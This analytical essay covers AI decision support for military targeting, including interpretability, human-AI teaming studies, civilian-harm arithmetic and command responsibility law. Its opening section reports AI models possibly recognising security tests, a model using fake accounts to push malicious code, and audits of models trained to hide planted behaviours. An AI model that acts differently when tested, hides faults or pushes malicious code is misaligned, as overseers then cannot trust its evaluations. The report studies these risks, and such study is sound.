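Newer models did better in repeats of the security test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models were better at recognising the test. Both organisations have unusually good access and skilled staff, so their disagreement suggests that the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside.

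Anthropic has become less confident in its own assessments. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of the incidents in security tests. Misalignment here means that a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

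METR, an independent American organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that risk report's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was light and drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

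The reviewers were reassured mainly because a model needs considerable ability to cause a catastrophe by itself. That reason does not apply to the brigade's assistant, which only has to put a rectangle in the wrong place to cause harm, because the brigade supplies the munition. The reviewers' other reasons concern how the developer trained and tested the model, and Jurkovic and colleagues found these weak.

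### Closed models and classified files

The published studies cover commercial models or versions of them that researchers altered for the research. A military assistant is usually a commercial model that has been trained further, and outsiders can rarely examine its weights or the classified files it was trained on.

The methods transfer easily. The American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT both derive from versions of Llama, whose weights anyone can download. In 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). A ministry's engineers could run this software and their own probes on a secure network without showing anyone the data, but they can't run either on a hosted model.

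The success rates are much less likely to transfer. In the AuditBench experiments, the best tool found the planted behaviour in 87 per cent of investigations when the models had learned it from descriptions and had received the weaker training against admitting it. The tool's advantage was modest for models that had learned from examples, and mostly vanished when they had also received the stronger training. A ministry that trains its assistant on proposals that officers accepted is teaching it by example, so its auditors should expect the harder case. But nobody has reason to train a military assistant to hide its faults, which should make them somewhat easier to find.

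Further training can also make earlier findings out of date. A probe for outdated reports that worked on the original Llama may fail on the ministry's version, and a replacement model built for the original may fit the new one poorly. The engineers therefore have to repeat the checks on the version the brigade will use. Their access to the files used in the further training gives them an advantage over a civilian laboratory that received only the assistant's weights. The successful teams in the 2025 experiment also had their model's training data.

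Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which simple interpretability methods revealed what some models had learned in further training. An outside laboratory given only the assistant's weights might therefore recover parts of the classified files. This risk gives the ministry a legitimate reason to refuse general access, but not to refuse access to a few outside experts with security clearance.

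Such experts could also measure how good the ministry's auditors are. They would train several copies of the assistant to have known faults, such as a tendency to ignore any report shorter than two lines, and mix them with unaltered copies. The share of faults the auditors find, and the number of unaltered copies they wrongly flag as faulty, would be better evidence than a success rate from AuditBench. However, the test would cover only faults that somebody had thought of planting, and the assistant may have a fault that nobody has imagined.

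## Giving the commander a usable understanding

The analyst who studied the munition's network summarized the findings for the commander in one sentence, saying that the network made mistakes on unpaved roads and had not been tested on snow. The analyst could have handed over the heat maps or the list of features instead. Experiments on how people use AI advice give some idea of which would help more, although most participants were civilians judging beer reviews, apartment prices and the like.

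A commander might want help predicting what the munition will do on a given road, noticing when to distrust a particular proposal from the assistant, and justifying the order afterwards to a superior or a court. An explanation that helps with one of these aims can hinder another. The assistant's paragraph of reasons makes an order easier to justify on paper, but it may not match how the model chose the rectangle, and it can distract the commander from the missing report about the market.

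### Easier to predict, harder to correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that added, for instance, $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, everyone saw the same flats and predicted prices, but only some people saw the formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each flat.

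People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's prices. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than the others did, although copying it would have made them more accurate. One flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected that price less than people who could not. In the fourth experiment, which had 800 participants, the test statistics imply a gap of about 0.37 standard deviations, a fairly small effect.

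The formula had probably drawn attention away from the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a notice that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and for them the formula made no detectable difference. It also made no detectable difference in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The brigade's staff could similarly mark their own rectangle on the map before they open the assistant's proposal.

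But the formula was useful to the researchers themselves. They chose the flat with three bathrooms because they could see how much the model would add for each bathroom. The brigade's analyst is in their position, with days to study the network and look for its weaknesses.

### Explanations that persuade

In many earlier studies, explanations seemed to help people, but the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that anything encouraging them to copy it would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance test.

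On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score reached 89 per cent. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI gave 88 per cent, which was not significantly different, and no kind of explanation significantly beat the confidence score on any of the three tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people with explanations did about 5 per cent better than people with only the confidence score. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and may have learned to rely on it less.

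DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a programme on explainable AI in 2021 with somewhat more favourable results. The programme's managers reported that users preferred systems with explanations. However, explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could cancel the benefit. The managers also reported that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, which matches the results for the book reviews but not for the other two tasks.

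Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. They measured differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. Where people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

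In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to collect the results of 420 papers. They again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because when the AI is better at the task, an explanation that merely persuades people to copy it also produces a gain.

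Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they did better (*g* = 0.30), but that estimate comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain the result. Bansal's participants got feedback after every answer, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond the confidence score.

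### How far the results carry over to officers

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to targeting. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew a little and 16 per cent for those who knew most. These figures include changes to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how much people relied on the AI and only indirectly how often they were wrong to do so.

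In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the estimated probability of following it was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the civilians. If officers react in the same way, a briefing on test results could affect how much they rely on a system.

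But the two groups differed in more than military training. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when people were more used to AI.

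Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets should have received AI advice about 524 times in those rounds. The paper counts 516 trials, which is close to that total, so it seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If that answer was correct and the cadet kept it, the cadet would count as rejecting the AI's advice.

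In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets and found that AI labels had no detectable effect on them. Each cadet watched twelve short films and decided whether to fire a remote weapon at a person who might be a threat. Some films had correct AI labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The cadets could see for themselves whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera, but the brigade commander can't see the truck before launch and so has much less evidence to check the AI's answer against.

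Israeli military personnel seem to have distrusted AI more than they relied on it blindly. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They were reluctant to accept its recommendations, particularly when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Explanations reduced this reluctance and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. This helps if the recommendations are sound, but Bansal's participants became more willing to accept advice when they saw explanations, whether it was good or bad.

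In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about using AI for strategic decisions and found that their trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. An earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), listed similar factors: a machine's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation. But surveys measure officers' attitudes rather than their decisions, and officers who say they want oversight may still accept an AI's proposal too quickly at the end of a long shift.

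The civilian findings on attention probably carry over to commanders, since a tired officer looking at a screen full of numbers can overlook an odd case as easily as anyone else. The rates at which people follow wrong advice carry over much less well, because they depend on skill, training and what people can see for themselves. None of these experiments tested serving commanders planning an attack over several hours with a staff to question, as in the brigade's case.

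### What to put in front of the commander

Error rates for each condition help the commander most directly to predict what the munition will do. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and others in which some participants learned how accurate an AI was on each type of case. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent, which was still below the AI's 73 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are poor at a task are also poor at judging when to trust the AI. The brigade can avoid this problem by reporting error rates for conditions that the commander can recognise. A commander may not be able to tell a canvas-roofed lorry from an army truck in a drone picture, but will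 know whether the road is paved.

A statement of a system's limits works best when it is shown at the moment those limits apply. The notice about unusual flats appeared next to the flat in question, and a warning on page 40 of a manual would probably have had less effect. The launch software could show "not tested on snow" whenever the forecast includes snow.

Less evidence supports showing example failures. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment in which explaining an AI's weaknesses to people improved their performance with it in a control task. Three pictures of misidentified dairy lorries would help a commander remember a weakness but not judge how common it is, so the commander would also need an error rate.

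Live confidence scores did well in Bansal's experiments but made no significant difference across the 2024 collection. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores first, because the raw scores did not reliably show how often the model was right. A correction made with summer pictures may fail in snow, when the operator most needs it. Puscas (2022) also warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that screens meant to make AI transparent add complexity, which can weaken human control. A live score might help the operator watching the munition, but the commander has to decide before a score is available.

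Practice with feedback looks promising, but combat is a poor source of feedback because the brigade may never learn what a distant munition hit. Exercises can use recorded flights and old intelligence files for which the staff know the right answers. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with perfect practice scores changed their answer after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for people who had misidentified every practice aircraft. A commander who has practised on fifty recorded flights should also know better when to doubt the munition.

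### Half a page for the brigade

Suppose the assistant proposes a daytime attack on an unpaved stretch of the supply route. A drone filmed the road yesterday. The assistant missed the report about the market, but the staff have found it. The briefing could begin with its most important sentence: "If we launch one munition at 10:00 tomorrow, it will probably hit a civilian lorry." The rest of the briefing answers the six questions, using test results invented for this example.

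| Question | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What will it treat as a target, and how often will it be wrong? | Vehicles that look like army trucks. On unpaved roads it mistakes 12 civilian lorries in 100 (48 of 400 edited pictures). The assistant missed the newer of two conflicting reports in 9 of 300 old files. | Whether the assistant was more careful because it recognised a test |
| 2. In which conditions does that hold? | Dry roads, summer, daylight, current software | Snow, dusk and night. Wheel ruts raise the network's score, so ruts in snow may too. |
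| 3. Where, for how long and how many times may it strike? | 4 km by 3 km, up to 40 minutes, one strike | Whether jamming affects its navigation |
| 4. What civilian harm should we expect? | 200 civilian lorries and 4 army trucks in 40 minutes, so about six in seven matches will be civilian. | How many people will be in the lorries or at the market |
| 5. How will a failure show itself, and can anyone stop it? | A wrong dive looks like a right one. Operators stopped 17 of 20 wrong dives in simulation. | How long the radio link will last under jamming |
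| 6. Which warning signs oblige us to act? | Snow, a software update, market stalls in the rectangle, a lost link or a strike on the wrong vehicle | Signs that nobody has yet connected with errors |

The fourth row combines the error rate with the traffic, so the commander does not have to. The briefing mentions the network's internal workings only once, where they suggest what could happen in snow. The analyst keeps the heat maps and can show them to the commander if asked.

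Even a short briefing can be misunderstood, so before the order a staff officer could test the commander by asking how the munition would respond to a civilian lorry on asphalt, an army truck on a dirt track and a farmer's truck on rutted snow. The right answer for the farmer's truck is that nobody knows. If the commander confidently predicts that the munition will ignore it, the staff need to explain the limits again.

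### When there are only seconds

In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people had less time and saw less of the aircraft, and they changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of having less time from that of seeing less of the aircraft. The best-known accounts of haste in war come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said they spent only seconds verifying each person on Lavender's list, mostly by confirming that the target was a man (Fortune, 2024). Fortune could not verify this, and the Israeli military replied that it attacks only military targets. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong.

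Whatever happened in Gaza, an officer with a few seconds can't check a paragraph of reasons against forty reports. Commanders and their staff can do much of the work earlier, when they have more time. Most of the munition's briefing will stay valid for weeks, so on the day the commander mainly has to check the traffic, the weather and the radio link. The assistant's proposals change every time, but the staff know one of its weaknesses, so they can search for newer reports about the same road before they read its reasons.

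### Confidence without full understanding

Some writers think a commander needs functional confidence in a system, meaning well-founded expectations of how it will perform, but not a full understanding of it. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust, which comes from familiarity with a particular person or thing, from confidence, which can come from test data even when one does not personally understand the system.

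*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position by starting from how armies already work. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and lets them decide how to carry it out. The paper proposes extending this relationship to machines, arguing that close control of every action is micromanagement that wastes what autonomous systems can do. It acknowledges that machines meet some of the principles of such command only in certain contexts. For example, a lieutenant who came across a crowded market would realise that the order no longer made sense, but the munition would not. The comparison therefore supports giving the munition tight limits, but not relying on its initiative.

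*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, asks for more. It argues that both the analyst and the commander must understand how and why a model produced a target and with what level of certainty, and that other intelligence should confirm the identification unless the certainty is close to 100 per cent. Requiring confirmation is sound, and the brigade's staff can provide it without knowing anything about neural networks. But understanding how the model produced the target is a better requirement for the analyst than for the commander. In Poursabzi's study, participants who saw exactly how their model worked became worse at catching its largest mistakes.

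Functional confidence can also help a commander justify an order. The judges in the Galić case asked what a reasonably well-informed person could have foreseen, and the half-page records what the commander knew about the error rate and the traffic. That record would be just as useful to a prosecutor if the commander launched despite the risks it showed.

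## Approving, limiting and stopping a particular attack

The half-page briefing describes how the munition performs in the conditions testers covered, but the commander must decide whether to launch it over a particular road on a particular morning. Suppose the developer has since retrained the network, and new tests on paved and unpaved roads show that it recognises 95 per cent of army trucks with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That is about the lowest false-alarm rate that a test on 300 independent pictures can support, even if the network makes no mistakes.

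### One weapon in two places

The brigade is considering a rectangle around a market town that holds 20 army trucks and 980 civilian ones. On average, the network will select 19 of the army trucks (95 per cent of 20) and about 10 of the civilian ones (1 per cent of 980), so about a third of its targets will be civilian. Each munition dives only once, so its chance of hitting a civilian truck is also roughly a third. That chance changes a great deal if the false-alarm rate is really 3 per cent, or if the brigade sends the same munition over a supply base instead.

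| Place | False-alarm rate | Army trucks selected | Civilian trucks selected | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town: 20 army, 980 civilian | 1% | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Town: 20 army, 980 civilian | 3% | 19 | 29.4 | 61% |
| Supply base: 200 army, 800 civilian | 1% | 190 | 8 | 4% |

A ratio of the quantities in the earlier formula shows why (*d* is the recognition rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, and *M* and *C* the numbers of military and civilian trucks):

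civilian matches / military matches = (*f* / *d*) × (*C* / *M*).

The first factor, *f*/*d*, describes the network, and with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent it is about 1/95 in both places. The second, *C*/*M*, describes the place, and it is 49 in the town and 4 at the base. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.08 per cent to bring the town's civilian share down to 4 per cent by improving the network alone. To support that figure, testers would need about 3,700 independent pictures on which the network made no mistakes.

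The same tested weapon can therefore be acceptable in one place and not in another. Interpretability research may help reduce the first factor, but studying the network cannot show how many trucks come to town on market day. If only 10 of the town's 1,000 trucks belong to the army, instead of the 20 the staff estimated, the civilian share is 51 per cent.

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes a case in which even perfect recognition of vehicle types would not be enough. An army wants to destroy a supply convoy at a canal bridge before the convoy disperses into a more populated area. One of the convoy's commercial trucks carries munitions or air-defence parts, but nobody knows which truck it is, and civilian vehicles keep mixing with the convoy. A network that never mistook a commercial truck for an army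 truck still could not find the one with the military cargo, because it looks like the others, so the army would need intelligence about what the trucks are carrying.

If there is time, the brigade can measure the civilian share of matches directly. It flies one munition over the town with the dive disabled, records every match, and has analysts identify the vehicles from better pictures. If 10 of 29 matches are civilian, the true share is probably between 20 and 53 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but the method requires no separate estimates of the traffic or the error rates. The result applies to the next day only if the traffic is similar.

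The calculation assumes the same false-alarm rate for every civilian truck, ignores buses and tractors, and supposes that the enemy is not trying to deceive the network. It counts trucks rather than people, although one truck may carry only a driver and another thirty farm workers. It also assumes that the network looks at each truck once, whereas a munition that circles for forty minutes may see the same truck many times. If the 1 per cent false-alarm rate applies to each look, and ten looks at a truck are independent, the chance of at least one false match is almost 10 per cent. In practice, repeated looks at the same truck are similar, so the true figure lies between 1 and 10 per cent. The commander should ask whether the testers counted mistakes per picture or per vehicle.

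None of these percentages is a legal threshold. The ICRC would probably reject both attacks. In its view, activating an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, and the brigade expects about eight such mistakes even at the supply base. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) disagrees. It argues that using an anti-tank weapon that might attack construction vehicles may still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical, no available weapon is more discriminate, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the military advantage.

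How civilian harm is weighed against military advantage depends heavily on what counts as one attack. The ICRC treats each strike on a vehicle as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. On that view, a dive at a civilian truck has no military advantage of its own to weigh against the harm. Someone who treats the whole operation as one attack can weigh the eight civilian trucks at the base against 190 army trucks, and the ten civilian trucks in the town against only 19 army trucks. The ICRC's rule is easier to apply, but taken literally it could forbid a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the pilots or gunners it would replace.

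### Limits in place of understanding

If no civilian vehicles are in the area, *C* is zero and the false-alarm rate no longer matters to civilians. The commander then needs to know only that the area has no civilian vehicles, not what the network responds to. Less extreme limits also help. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes controls on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how people supervise it as ways to reduce or compensate for the weapon's unpredictability.

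The table applies some limits to the town, using figures invented for the example.

| Plan | Army trucks selected | Civilian trucks selected | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further limits | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Stricter threshold | 12 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Twenty minutes beside the depot | 11.4 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Warning that halves civilian traffic | 19 | 4.9 | 21% |
| Three munitions only | 2.0 | 1.0 | 34% |
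| Operator confirms every match | 17.1 | 1.5 | 8% |

Restricting the types of target makes it easier to answer the first of the six questions, what the system will treat as a target and how often it will be wrong. The brigade could set the munition to attack only tanks, which civilians do not drive, but that would not stop the supplies, because tanks do not carry them. It could instead keep trucks as the target and raise the threshold score from 0.9 to 0.97. In the table, the network then recognises only 60 per cent of army trucks but mistakes 0.2 per cent of civilian trucks for army ones. The commander can rely on those figures only if testers have measured them at the new threshold.

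A smaller area does not necessarily lower the civilian share. If the brigade cuts the rectangle in half at random, it halves the number of both kinds of truck, and a third of the matches are still civilian. To lower that share, it has to find a place and time with a smaller proportion of civilian trucks. In the table, drones have watched a stretch of road beside the army's depot and found that 12 army trucks and 90 civilian ones use it during twenty minutes each morning. Limiting the attack to that place and time helps with questions 2, 3 and 4 because the conditions are more uniform, the munition has less room and time to go wrong, and the staff can estimate the harm from a recent count. But the brigade uses several mornings of drone time and gives up the army trucks elsewhere, and the enemy may change its timetable.

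The brigade could broadcast a warning that the road will be dangerous after a certain hour, to keep civilians away. This would also make the fourth question easier to answer, but it gives up surprise, and the army trucks may stay away too. Some civilians will not hear the warning or will have to drive anyway, but they remain civilians. Armies once relied on fences and warning signs to protect people from landmines, but Boulanin and colleagues note that these proved ineffective. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

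Limiting the number of strikes reduces the total harm but leaves each munition as likely to hit a civilian truck as before. The limit mainly protects against a network that performs much worse than its test report indicated. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021), from the American defence think tank CNAS, warns that the consequences of such a failure could be far greater when no human is in the loop. If the brigade launches one munition at a time and inspects the wreck after each strike, a single error cannot be repeated across a whole batch. Questions 3 and 6 become easier because the maximum number of strikes is known and each result can serve as a warning. This approach is slower, and a few good results are weak evidence that the network is reliable. Even if one strike in three hits a civilian truck, three munitions in a row will all hit army trucks about 29 per cent of the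 time.

Human confirmation offers the best trade-off in the table, assuming that operators catch 85 per cent of the wrong matches, as they did in the briefing's simulation, and wrongly reject a tenth of the right ones. They may catch fewer, because they see the lorry through the same camera as the network and the same things may mislead both. If they catch only half of the wrong matches, the civilian share is 22 per cent. Boulanin and colleagues also point out that if an operator approves the machine's choices without scrutiny, the weapon is in effect autonomous.

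Confirmation makes it easier to answer the fifth question, how a failure will show itself and whether anyone can stop the system. Confirmation also requires a working radio link and enough people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from robotics research that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and a safety officer. By that rule, one munition needs three people and five need eleven. Those people must also stay alert. After American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the commander in charge asked how to establish vigilance after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

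An operator also cannot correct every mistake at the last moment. CNA (2018), an American organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that human control over only the trigger pull will not adequately protect civilians. An operator who sees a genuine army truck will approve the strike, even if the assistant has overlooked a report that the truck is delivering aid under a truce.

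Finally, the commander can choose another weapon. An operator of the brigade's video-guided missile selects a particular truck, which makes the first and fifth questions much easier to answer. However, each target takes a skilled operator's time, and the enemy can jam the video feed. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If the missile is available and would spare more civilians, the rules on precautions may require the commander to use it. The autonomous munition can also be the better choice, for instance if the only alternative is unguided artillery fired at the town.

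### What the operator would have to see

The duty to cancel an attack is hard to fulfil unless someone can see which vehicle the munition has selected and what surrounds it. A map that marked each match with a red dot would show that the munition was working, but not that it had selected a bus.

The operator also needs time to stop an attack. Suppose the munition's dive lasts eight seconds. The video arrives one second late, the operator takes four seconds to recognise a lorry, the order to break off takes another second to arrive, and the munition needs two seconds to pull up. That uses all eight seconds, so if the operator hesitates, the munition hits the lorry. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, suggests that autonomous systems may need to operate at human speed for this reason. After each match, the munition could circle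 for twenty seconds before diving, with the vehicle marked on the operator's screen, though some army trucks would reach cover in that time.

Software can react faster than an operator. An onboard monitor could check each picture for blur or poor light, or detect unfamiliar pictures, and prevent the dive within a fraction of a second. It would catch snow or a dirty lens, but probably not a farmer's canvas-roofed truck on a sunny day.

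The network's internal activity might reveal some of the mistakes this monitor misses. Suppose the analyst finds that the retrained network still responds to wheel ruts. The munition's computer could calculate each score twice, once normally and once with the "ruts" feature suppressed, and call off the strike if the second score fell below 0.9. The extra calculation need not take long, so this check could run during an attack. But it would address only the weakness the analyst had already found, and it would stop the munition from attacking some army trucks on rutted roads. It would also change the weapon's behaviour, so testers would have to measure its error rates again.

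Neither kind of monitor would detect that a market had opened beside the road. The network scores vehicles, and a crowd next to an army truck need not affect the truck's score. The brigade needs a second drone with a wider view, or someone reading new reports who can reach the operator quickly. The ICRC says that attackers must, where feasible, keep collecting information during an attack, and that instructions issued beforehand are not a sufficient precaution on their own. The assistant could help by searching incoming reports for signs of civilians. A false alarm would only delay the brigade, but the staff cannot treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the road is clear.

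The number of matches can also provide a warning. The staff expect about 29 matches in the town over forty minutes. If the munition reports 25 in the first five minutes, either the traffic or the network is not as they assumed, and they should suspend the attack until they know which.

### When the radio link fails

The commander has to decide before launch what the munition does if the enemy jams the link. The ICRC wants weapons that a person cannot monitor and deactivate to have an effective mechanism for destroying or neutralising themselves, and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose.

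One safe arrangement is for permission to expire unless the operator renews it every two minutes. If it expires, the munition stops looking for targets and flies to an empty field. Jamming then causes at most two minutes of unsupervised searching instead of forty. But the enemy can also defeat the munition by jamming it, so a brigade under pressure will be tempted to let it keep searching without renewal.

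On-board monitors would still work without the link, but it is unclear how far the commander may rely on them. States seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to help carry out their legal duties, within limits (SIPRI, 2023). The ICRC holds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. The monitors described above can check an image or the network's response to it, but not whether the expected harm has become excessive. If the brigade wants the munition to keep attacking without a link, it has to choose an area and a period in which the commander can reasonably expect nothing to require cancelling the attack.

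## Investigating a wrongful strike

Suppose the brigade launches the original munition over the unpaved stretch of road, and it dives at a dairy lorry and kills three people. An investigator has to establish what the munition and the assistant did and why, what the commander knew at launch, and what the commander should have known. Engineers can help explain what the systems did, but evidence of the commander's knowledge has to come from briefings, messages and witnesses.

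Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) describe several kinds of inquiry that states hold in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Some armed forces routinely assess every strike. A safety investigation looks for technical faults, an administrative one establishes the facts and can find failures across an organisation, and a criminal one looks for people to prosecute. Bo and colleagues think administrative inquiries are particularly important for autonomous weapons, because harm may result from many small failures instead of one person's intent. In the brigade's case, the testers did not record road surfaces, and perhaps a staff officer forgot to pass on the analyst's warning. Neither lapse would necessarily be a crime, but the state would still be responsible if it had failed to take feasible precautions.

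### Ordering an attack or failing to prevent a crime

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes people directly liable for crimes they commit themselves, jointly with others or through another person. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who deliberately sends the munition to kill farmers is directly liable, just as if he had shot them himself.

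Wrongful strikes will rarely be that clear. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that when a weapon chooses its own targets in complex surroundings, nobody can say that the commander intended a crime or knew that one would occur. The Galić judges accepted recklessness, but the ICC does not. It treats a consequence as foreseen only if it was virtually certain.

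Test results can bring a commander close to that certainty. According to the half-page briefing, about 86 per cent of the munition's matches on the unpaved road will be civilian. If the brigade launches three munitions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one hits a civilian lorry is 1 − 0.14³, or 99.7 per cent. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that the attack was directed at civilians, or that the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Lawyers could argue at length about whether a commander who hoped to hit an army truck directed the attack at a civilian lorry.

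Commanders can also be liable for failing to stop their subordinates' crimes, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I applies when a subordinate commits a breach and the superior knew, or had "information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, but did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 87 requires states to make commanders prevent breaches, teach their troops the rules and act against offenders. Article 28 of the Rome Statute is similar but also requires that the crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

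### Whether a munition can be a subordinate

These rules assume a human subordinate, but a munition cannot intend a crime, learn the law or go to prison. Buchan and Tsagourias think the rules can still apply to autonomous cyber weapons, because a commander gives such a weapon orders, monitors it and can withdraw it, much as with a soldier. They treat the wrongful act alone as the "crime", without requiring a guilty mind. They argue that a soldier with a severe mental illness who kills civilians may be excused, but a commander who could have prevented the killing is not. The duty to repress crimes would then mean correcting the fault or taking the weapon out of service.

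The argument captures an important part of the commander's duty, but it blurs the difference between a crime and an accident. A stray artillery shell that hits a lorry does not commit a crime, and it is hard to see why a misdirected munition should be different because it has a camera. If the act alone were enough to make a crime, every dive onto the wrong target would be a crime that somebody failed to prevent.

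Command responsibility applies more easily one level up. If the brigade commander knowingly sends munitions against civilians, the divisional commander has a human subordinate who is committing a crime, and must intervene. If the brigade commander is merely careless, there may be no crime for the divisional commander to prevent, and state responsibility and military discipline have to cover the case.

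### When a warning counts

Article 86 depends on the information a commander had. The ICTY asked whether the commander "had reason to know", which required available information, even if general, that would have put the commander on notice. The test under Article 28 is whether the commander "should have known", and Buchan and Tsagourias take this to include a duty to seek information. They do not accept a lack of technical expertise as an excuse. In their view, a technical report, a misidentification during an exercise or even a press article about a defect can put a commander on notice. A commander who assesses the information reasonably but reaches the wrong conclusion is not guilty.

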